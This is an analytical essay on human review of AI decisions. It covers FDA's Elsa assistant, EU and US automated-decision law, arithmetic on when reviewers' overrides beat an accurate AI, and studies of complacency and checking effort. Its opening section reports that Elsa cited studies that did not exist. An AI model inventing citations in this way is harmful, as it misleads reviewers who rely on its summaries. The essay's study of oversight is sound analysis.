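FDA staff have worked with an AI assistant since June 2025, when the agency launched Elsa, which is based on a large language model. The FDA said that Elsa would help employees, from scientific reviewers to investigators, with reading, writing and summarising. Its examples included summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels and identifying high-priority targets for inspection. FDA officials still decide whether to approve a product. When the agency offered staff more autonomous AI tools in December 2025, it said that using them was optional and that they had safeguards, including human oversight.

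In July 2025 CNN reported that, according to FDA employees, Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. A reviewer can catch an invented citation fairly easily by looking for the study, but an omission is harder to catch. If Elsa leaves one worrying side effect out of a summary of several hundred reports, the reviewer can find it only by going back to the reports, which the summary was meant to spare her. Neither of the FDA's announcements gave a figure for how often staff catch such mistakes.

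Annex VII of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires the people responsible for a notified body's final certification decisions to be its own employees, with suitable knowledge and experience. The rule predates today's AI assistants and does not settle how much of an assessment an AI may draft before those employees see it. It is unclear how widely notified bodies use such assistants, or on what terms.

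### When a credit score counts as the decision

Two bodies of law outside product safety deal more directly with the review itself. The older is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

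Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities said that human oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under that reading, a bank could not avoid Article 22 by hiring a clerk to click "confirm" on every automated refusal.

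The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

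The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

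Under the judgment, an adviser can now be treated as the decider if its advice nearly always prevails, which makes bank employees' formal power to decide less important. The Court did not say that these employees fail to think. It also gave no percentage for "strongly", so a lender cannot tell from the judgment how often its staff would have to depart from the score.

California has written a similar idea into rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means, analyse it together with other relevant facts, and have the power to decide differently as a result. If a business's reviewers meet all three conditions, its system does not count as replacing human decision-making, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Human review removes a duty here,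 as it does in the FDA's exemption, but California requires the reviewer to carry out the analysis, while the FDA's criterion 4 requires only that the software enable her to.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado goes further by starting with the assumption that the AI's output mattered. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The act covers important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, and it protects consumers, defined to include employees and job applicants.

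The Act applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision. Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. An employer could easily say that its recruiters only glance at the scores, and an applicant would have no way to prove otherwise. The legislature allowed the Attorney General to address this problem through presumptions.

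The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume material influence if the system produces something like a rank, score or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption. The evidence that counts includes proof that:

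- the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority to conduct her own review;
- she had the subject-matter expertise for it;
- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

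This list is closer than Article 26 of the AI Act to the steps a reviewer must complete to correct an error. It mentions time, where Article 26 uses the broader word "support". Time, authority and expertise are only conditions for a good review, while the first and last items on the list concern what the reviewer actually did.

Even the first item leaves room for deference. A manager who sees a low score before an interview may interpret every hesitant answer in its light, and would still have reviewed substantial other information. In August the Attorney General proposed two possible standards. The first counted an independent judgment, recorded by the decider before the output became available, as evidence against influence. The second omitted this and concentrated on other information, authority and understanding. The October draft followed the second standard, according to Crenshaw (2026)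 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the choice. That standard is easier for employers to meet, but it leaves out the clearest proof that the score did not shape the manager's view.

### Agreement with an accurate adviser

The Chamber had a more serious objection to the October draft, which applied the presumption only if the software's output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software triggers the presumption.

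A simple calculation supports the argument about correlation. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a reviewer working alone is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A reviewer who never looks at the AI's answers would therefore agree with it 86% of the time, while one who rubber-stamps everything would agree 100% of the time. A single agreement multiplies the odds that the reviewer is rubber-stamping by only about 1.16 (1 ÷ 0.86). If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 97%, they agree on about 96% of cases, and a single agreement is even weaker evidence of rubber-stamping. The SCHUFA test has the same problem, since a bank might follow nearly every score because the scores are good.

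However, the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer is the party that knows what its recruiters read and how long they spent on it. The evidence that rebuts the presumption mostly concerns how the review was done, not its result, so an employer can still rebut it when a careful reviewer always agrees with an accurate system. The reviewer needs a record of her work, preferably one made at the time. An explanation written months later would be weaker evidence because memory is unreliable, as it was for the airline pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

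In the adopted rules' hiring example, the presumption rests on the manager having seen the score. This trigger largely avoids the objection about accuracy, although it covers more decisions. The rules now list disagreement with the output as rebuttal evidence, which could lead an employer that wants to look independent to encourage its recruiters to reject a few good recommendations. Overriding the AI in one case also doesn't show how a recruiter will handle later cases.

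The presumption has a limited effect because it determines only whether the Act covers a system, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone. Staney adds that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, that companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and that in early December the rules were adopted but not yet final. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

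If the Act does apply, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the system's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer has 45 days to complete that review. Crenshaw notes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, and objects that the draft rules demanded more. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" with the review. The reviewer therefore cannot defer to an AI's advice, but also loses its help in spotting what she has missed.

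## When a human override improves on an accurate AI

Under Colorado's rules, a decision that departs from the AI's output counts as evidence that a person really made it, but the departure may still be a mistake. When a reviewer overrides an AI on a yes-or-no question, she either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI is very accurate, there are far fewer errors to correct than right answers she could overturn.

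### The break-even point

Suppose software recommends whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a radiologist decides. Whether her review improves on the software alone depends on three numbers:

- AI accuracy (a), the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation is right;
- the catch rate (d), the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides;
- the false-override rate (f), the share of right recommendations that she overrides.

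The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left its recommendation alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all cases. It is also right if the AI was wrong and she overrode it, which happens in (1 − a)d of cases. Adding these gives:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The software alone would score a. The difference is (1 − a)d − af, or the errors she corrects minus the right answers she spoils. Review beats the AI alone only if that difference is positive, which means:

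d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy it is 9, so the radiologist must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The number rises to 99 at 99% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%. Even a radiologist who catches every error of a 99% accurate system will do more harm than good if she also rejects more than about 1% of its correct recommendations.

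The table shows one reviewer's results on 1,000 cases with four systems. With each system, she catches half of the errors (d = 0.5) and rejects one in twenty correct answers (f = 0.05).

| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 |
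| 99% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | −44.5 |

The reviewer's overrides correct as many errors as they introduce when the AI is about 91% accurate. With the 99% accurate system, only about one in eleven of her overrides is right, although she is as skilled as she was with the 80% accurate system.

When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides improve on the AI only if more than half of them are right. A hospital could therefore check whether its radiologists' overrides help by following up only the cases in which they overrode the software, without looking for the errors they missed.

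The students in Skitka's flight simulator did slightly better than their computer aid would have done alone. They correctly handled 47% of the events on which the aid failed and mishandled 5.65% of those on which it was right, so the first rate was 8.3 times the second. It had to be more than 7.3 times the second for the students to improve on the aid, because the aid was right on 88% of events and wrong on 12%. If the aid had been right on 90% of events and the students had behaved the same way, they would have done slightly worse than the aid alone.

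A reviewer who overrides the AI whenever she would have answered differently ends up with her own accuracy, so she improves on the AI only if she is better at the task. A less accurate reviewer can still help if she overrides selectively. Suppose she works with a 99% accurate system and overrides one in ten of its errors but only one in 2,000 of its right answers. In 100,000 cases, she corrects 100 errors and changes about 50 right answers to wrong ones. She also misses 900 errors and overrides the system about once in 670 cases, so an auditor who looked only at her override rate might think she was approving answers without checking them.

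The table holds d and f fixed as the AI improves, but in practice both would probably change. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch. Its users may also trust it more, which would lower both rates. Whether overrides help depends on the ratio of d to f, which won't necessarily rise as fast as the threshold.

The condition is stricter for tasks with many possible answers. If a reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one only half the time, the ratio she needs doubles, because only half of those rejections correct the error.

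### When one mistake costs more than another

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error costs k times as much as a wrong override, review is worthwhile when:

k(1 − a)d > af

For the reviewer in the table, k must exceed 1.9 when the AI is 95% accurate, 9.9 at 99% and about 100 at 99.9%. So if missed errors are harmful enough, using a reviewer can be justified even when the reviewer makes the overall score worse.

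Human review may not always help in medicine, even though a missed disease can be fatal, because k depends on what the AI has recommended. Suppose that in a breast-screening program, missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for further tests. When the AI clears a scan, an uncorrected error is a missed cancer and a wrong override is a needless recall, so k is 20. When it recommends a recall, these harms are reversed, so k is one twentieth.

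The program's accuracy also differs between the two groups, because most women screened do not have cancer. Suppose it is right about 999 of every 1,000 women it clears, but only about 200 of every 1,000 it wants to recall. The same reviewer, with d at 0.5 and f at 0.05, then has these effects:

- Among 1,000 recommended recalls, she cancels 400 needless ones and sends home 10 women with cancer. Counting each missed cancer as 20 needless recalls, she gains 400 and loses 200.
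- Among 1,000 cleared scans, she has an even chance of finding the one cancer, worth 10 on the same scale, and recalls about 50 healthy women.

The radiologist's review improves results on scans the AI recalls but worsens them on scans it clears, even though the feared error, a missed cancer, occurs among the cleared scans. These figures are invented, and giving missed cancers more weight would change the result. But they show why a single accuracy figure, such as the one Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare, may not be enough for a hospital to know where its radiologists should override the AI.

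### Experts and planted errors in teaching videos

To estimate both d and f, researchers have to show reviewers a mix of right and wrong recommendations. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated every video alone. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and its reasons, recorded how much they agreed, and could change their own score.

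In the second round, the researchers placed seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong, among the real AI scores. Each differed from the AI's original score by at least two points. The experts' instructions were to "verify, don't copy", with no mention that any scores had been altered. The researchers discarded seeded errors that an expert could not have checked from the video, then compared the remaining 26 with 80 scores that the AI had got right to within a point.

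The experts objected to 44% of the seeded errors and 10% of the correct scores. If every objection had become an override, d/f would have been 4.4, and review would have helped only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time. They objected more often to larger errors, 29% of the time for two-point errors and 55% for four-point errors, which would put the break-even accuracy at about 74% and 85% respectively.

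The real system was more accurate than that, with 92% of its scores within a point of the researchers' reference answer. In 1,000 such scores, experts with these rates would have objected to about 35 of the 80 wrong ones and 92 of the 920 right ones.

This calculation is rough and may overstate how well the reviewers did. A viewer could verify the seeded errors, but natural errors may be subtler. Objecting to a score of 2 also doesn't establish whether the right score is 4 or 5. However, some objections to "correct" scores may have been reasonable, since those scores could be a point off.

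The experts did not turn their objections into overrides. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where they saw a seeded error and in 17% of cases where they saw a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their rating. Often this was the right response. The experts had already rated the videos themselves, and their scores stood unless they changed them, so an expert who recognised a seeded error had good reason to keep her own score.

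When an AI drafts an X-ray report, its text stands unless the radiologist changes it, so an error remains if she doubts it but doesn't act. Hesitation like this can help or harm a decision, depending on whether the human's or the AI's answer is the default.

The study also shows that it can be hard to tell whether the AI or the experts using it are more accurate. The AI's scores differed from the researchers' reference answers by 0.55 points on average, and the AI-assisted experts' scores differed by 0.73. Against the consensus of the experts' first ratings, the AI was off by 0.85 and the assisted experts by 0.68. Neither standard is neutral, because the researcher who settled the reference answers had read the AI's comments and the experts had helped form the consensus.

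### People and AI in pairs

Many experiments report only the accuracy of people, of AI and of the two together. These figures can't separate d from f, but they can show whether the pair beats the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone statistically pooled the results of 106 such experiments. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), it found that pairing improved results where people alone were better than the AI, but that adding a person made results significantly worse where the AI alone was better.

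The formula predicts this if people override mainly because they disagree. The meta-analysis is dated in one respect, because its experiments used older, weaker systems. As AI improves, pairing people with it will go from helping to hurting on more tasks, though reviewers may also learn to behave differently.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla cite the review in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, arguing that once AI is consistently better than physicians, keeping a physician in place to correct it is likely to make care worse. The review supports only a weaker claim, since a team that is no better than the AI is not necessarily worse. Two of the four also have a financial interest, as Medical Economics points out. Neal Khosla runs the health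 company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Results on simulated cases strongly support the essay's premise that AI is pulling ahead. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that turns 304 difficult New England Journal of Medicine cases into step-by-step exercises. A physician or an AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis, while a language model with access to the case file supplies the requested information. In October 2026 Microsoft published new results in Science. Its system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians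 47%.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists. They also worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases. Still, the gap is very large, and it is not confined to the rare diseases that medical journals often feature.

An AI that is right 83% of the time still makes many errors a reviewer could correct. If diagnosis were a two-answer task, the reviewer's catch rate would need to be only about 5 times her false-override rate. But a physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis whenever she preferred her own would lower accuracy to 36%. She might do much better by rejecting only diagnoses that clearly conflict with a test result, because spotting a conflict is often easier than thinking of the right disease. Microsoft's comparison doesn't report a catch rate or false-override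 rate, so it can't settle how useful she would be.

For its next study, Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital interact with MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would show where physicians and the AI disagree, but not what physicians do when they see its advice, so the study may not settle whether their overrides improve on the AI.

### Why people override good advice

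People often override a better adviser because they overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for being accurate. An AI fact-checker based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the 2024 experiment, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true, and they told participants so.

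Participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by always following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, its advice was no better than chance, and people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

In a second round with different participants, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people who didn't. Those who saw them were still about one percentage point less accurate than the AI alone. Comparing only the two human groups would have shown the benefit of the AI's help but not this gap.

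Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the cause. In the first round, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to their own evidence and to the AI's, and compared this with the best possible weighting. Removing people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

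These participants knew how reliable the AI was and gave its advice roughly the right weight, but they misjudged their own reliability. This is a problem for rules that rely on informing the reviewer, because instructions for use that describe the software's limits would not correct that misjudgment.

Professionals may override an AI too often for different reasons than amateurs do. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The fact-checking paper hypothesizes that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Both mistakes lead to too many overrides, but amateurs need feedback on their own record,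 while radiologists need better reasons to trust the software.

The August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper also estimates the effect of a stronger adviser. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The researchers predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would score 83.0%. For GPT-4o, the same method gives 74.1% for people and 73.3% for the AI alone. The stronger adviser would therefore make people about nine points more accurate, but their review would go from a 0.8-point gain over the AI alone to a 3.4-point loss.

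This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It assumes that people respond to a stated probability as they did in 2024, whichever model it comes from. People might well defer more to a system they know to be better, but the method had predicted the second round's results to within 1.6 points for each arrangement tested.

Errors in the answer key also become a problem. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than its score, and a person who overrode it in such a case may have made the answer worse. If an AI is 99% accurate and the answer key is wrong 1% of the time, the key contains as many errors as the AI makes, so the measured rate at which people catch the AI's errors may mean very little.

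In bail decisions, researchers can't simply count good and bad overrides, because a court can learn whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases him. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method for dealing with this problem and applied it to judges who overrode an algorithm's risk scores. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A minority did better, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

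### Distrust does not guarantee correction

An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece suggests that distrusting AI enough to override it does not make people good at catching its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

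When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

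The teachers corrected the supposed AI less than the supposed colleague, but only when the grading was harsh. They did this even though they rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI look competent. Their evidence is weak, because they asked teachers about the AI's ability only after the grading, and the teachers rated it below a human colleague in both conditions. The difference in behaviour is better established, since the researchers assigned the labels at random. This difference means a reviewer's catch rate isn't fixed. The same teacher may catch an AI's generous mistakes but miss its severe ones, which would hurt students who deserved better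 marks.

The experiment covers only half of the formula, because every mark the teachers saw was wrong. It can't show how often they would have rejected a correct one. The checklist also removed most of the difficulty of grading, so a teacher with 30 ambiguous essays might behave differently.

### Which overrides are worth making

The break-even condition applies to any group of cases, and an AI that is accurate overall can be inaccurate for a few groups. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 10 wrong, and 6 of those errors are among 20 patients with an implant that was rare in its training images. The system is 99% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for these patients, so the reviewer needs a ratio of just 2.3 to break even on them. If the reviewer from the table overrode freely across all 1,000 scans, she would lose a net 44.5 right answers. If she used the same judgment only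 on the 20 patients with the implant and otherwise accepted the AI's answer, she would correct 3 errors and spoil 0.7 right answers.

To improve on an accurate AI, a reviewer has to know which cases it is likely to get wrong. Unusual cases are a reasonable place to look. Medical Economics reports that a few studies published since 2024 still found physicians matching or beating AI, including on cases with atypical features. Similarly, a loan officer has reason to doubt a scoring system's assessment of an applicant with an irregular income if she knows that its data include few such applicants. But almost any case can seem unusual when examined closely, and a reviewer who finds an exception in every tenth file is overriding the AI too freely.

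Reviewers have a stronger reason to override the AI when they have information it never received. In the radiology experiment, giving radiologists contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but giving them the AI's predictions did not. The doctor who reads about a penicillin allergy in a note the software could not open has this kind of information. She may be a worse prescriber than the software on average and still be right to overrule it, because its accuracy record is a poor guide to its reliability for a patient whose allergy it has missed.

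The same radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it was not. If a radiologist and the software both flag a possible tumour because of the same shadow, she has only one piece of evidence. If the software flags the shadow and she thinks it is harmless, her impression still adds no information, because it is a second reading of something the software has already taken into account. She has better grounds for an override if she can name a fact that the software did not have.

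Some of what people know concerns the purpose of the decision. The Greek teachers wrote that an AI could not allow for a student's illness, a learning difficulty or lessons missed because a teacher was absent. A teacher who raises a mark for such a reason may be right to do so, but her mark would count as a false override when measured against the checklist. Before an employer or a regulator calculates f, it has to decide whether it wants the reviewer to apply the AI's standard more accurately or to apply a different one.

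Even without extra information, a reviewer can help if her mistakes differ from the AI's. If she fails on the same cases, her catch rate is close to zero, however good her overall score. In the fact-checking experiment, the overlap was small. Participants' unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's among true statements and among false ones, which helps explain why people could add something when the AI was unsure. But Sol was rarely near 50%, and even the best division of work between people and Sol would beat Sol alone by only an estimated 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o.

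An expert can improve on an accurate AI more easily if she knows a specific weakness in it than if she only hopes that her judgment differs from its own. The system that scored teaching videos overrated what appeared on screen by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.24 for qualities that it could judge from the transcript. An expert who knew this could be most skeptical of the visual scores. But when Dong and colleagues ran the same system on a GPT model instead of Google's Gemini, the average bias on the visual scores almost disappeared. An expert who kept lowering those scores after such a switch would be correcting an error that the system had mostly stopped making.

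## Whether reviewers keep checking and keep their skills

An expert who knows an AI's weakness can correct the resulting errors only if she is still looking for them. Checking takes effort, and she has less reason to check when the AI is more accurate. Her catch rate, which was treated as fixed in the override arithmetic, may therefore fall as the AI improves.

### When a check is worth the effort

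Suppose a radiologist can approve an AI's draft report at once or check it first. The check is worth its cost if:

(1 − a) × s × L > c

Here 1 − a is the chance that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, L is the loss this would avoid, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the radiologist considers a missed error as bad as losing 100 minutes of her own time. If the AI is 90% accurate, the average check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 minutes, twice the time it takes, but if the AI is 99% accurate, it saves only 0.8 minutes, a fifth of the time it takes.

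By her own calculation, she would be right to stop checking the 99% accurate system. But a missed tumour harms the patient far more than losing 100 minutes would, and the radiologist bears only part of that harm. Checking would make sense to her only if she valued avoiding an error at more than 500 minutes. The hospital might well value it that highly, so it could want her to make checks that she has no personal reason to make.

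Reviewers also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice by treating a check as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and costs 600 minutes if it gets through. The reviewer should stop once the chance that an uncaught error remains has fallen to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, because further searching would then cost more than it saves. Applied to three levels of accuracy, the model gives these results:

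| AI accuracy | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Final reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 99% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 99.9% | none | 0% | 0.1% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the ideal reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per report, but the final reports contain as many errors as before. Her catch rate falls sharply even though she is neither lazy nor biased. A low catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is doing her job badly, but it does make her a weak safeguard under a law that relies on her to catch errors.

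Misjudging the AI does more harm. If she believes it is 99% accurate when it is only 90% accurate, she checks for 50 seconds and about 8.5% of reports go out with an error. She saves about 12 minutes of working time per report, but after counting the harm from the extra errors she is 33.5 minutes worse off. A run of good drafts can easily mislead her into this mistake. After 50 correct drafts in a row, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. She would need to check 352 drafts fully and find no errors to be equally confident that checking is no longer worthwhile.

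Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may respond differently, so the idea also needs testing with human reviewers.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and asked each to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, and told the recruiters to judge mathematical ability alone, so he knew the right answer for each applicant. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

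Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 without feedback. The main results cover those last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figures for the AI groups combine his estimated effects with the average for recruiters without AI.

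| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Decisions that followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | – | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent no longer than those without, and the difference between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the effort model, since people examined applications longer when they knew that the AI was often wrong. The groups did not differ clearly in how many sections of an application they opened, so the extra time probably went into reading and thinking. The extra time also fell within the hour, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the scored applications to 7.8 in the second.

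The experiment is better known for the claim that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI were correct one percentage point more often, a difference chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.5). They scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking" without mentioning this difference between the two measures.

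Recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI scored about 74% because they kept rejecting good advice. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation unread, so "falling asleep" is also an odd description of their mistakes. Dell'Acqua's formal model assumes that anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer, so in the model less effort always means more mistakes, but real recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

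He does not report catch rates, but his figures allow a rough estimate. By this estimate, recruiters overrode about 95% of the errors of the 75% accurate AI but only about half of those of the 85% accurate one. False overrides also fell, from about 31% of correct recommendations to 22%. The ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate therefore dropped from about 3.1 to 2.4, while the ratio needed to beat the AI rose from 3 to 5.7. The exact values are doubtful, because a 95% catch rate is suspiciously high for people who were right 72% of the time on their own. Still, they suggest that a more accurate AI lowers the catch rate while making the break-even condition harder to meet.

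Dell'Acqua found that most of the benefit of the 75% accurate AI came from experienced recruiters. With the near-perfect AI, they gained 10.9 percentage points while inexperienced recruiters gained 16.8, apparently because experienced recruiters were more willing to go against its advice. Experience may therefore help reviewers when the AI is poor but hurt them when it is excellent. However, recruiters rated their own experience, and the differences between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance.

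The task lasted about an hour, the applications contained little information, and a mistake cost the recruiter a fraction of a small bonus. Results for an AI that is wrong in 15% or 25% of cases are also weak evidence about one that is wrong in 1%. The paper has circulated since 2022, and no direct replication appears to have been published. The closest supporting evidence is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. On this evidence, a better AI reduces checking, but it is unproven that a worse AI leads to better decisions.

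### Steady automation and rare errors

Research on pilots has linked reliable automation to poor monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system detected malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

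After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Constant reliability seems to weaken monitoring, perhaps because people settle on a fixed idea of how much attention the system needs. This is a concern for AI review because a radiologist may use the same version of a product for months.

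The effect disappeared when monitoring was people's only task. They then caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The effort model can explain this, since checking takes less effort when it draws no attention from other work. But a reviewer with a single task can still miss the AI's errors, as Dratsch's mammogram experiment showed. A malfunction shown on a gauge is probably easier to recognise than a wrong cancer score.

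A reviewer who does look may still overlook an error because errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that established this. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same happened with AI errors, a reviewer would catch a smaller share of them as the AI improved, even if she examined every case.

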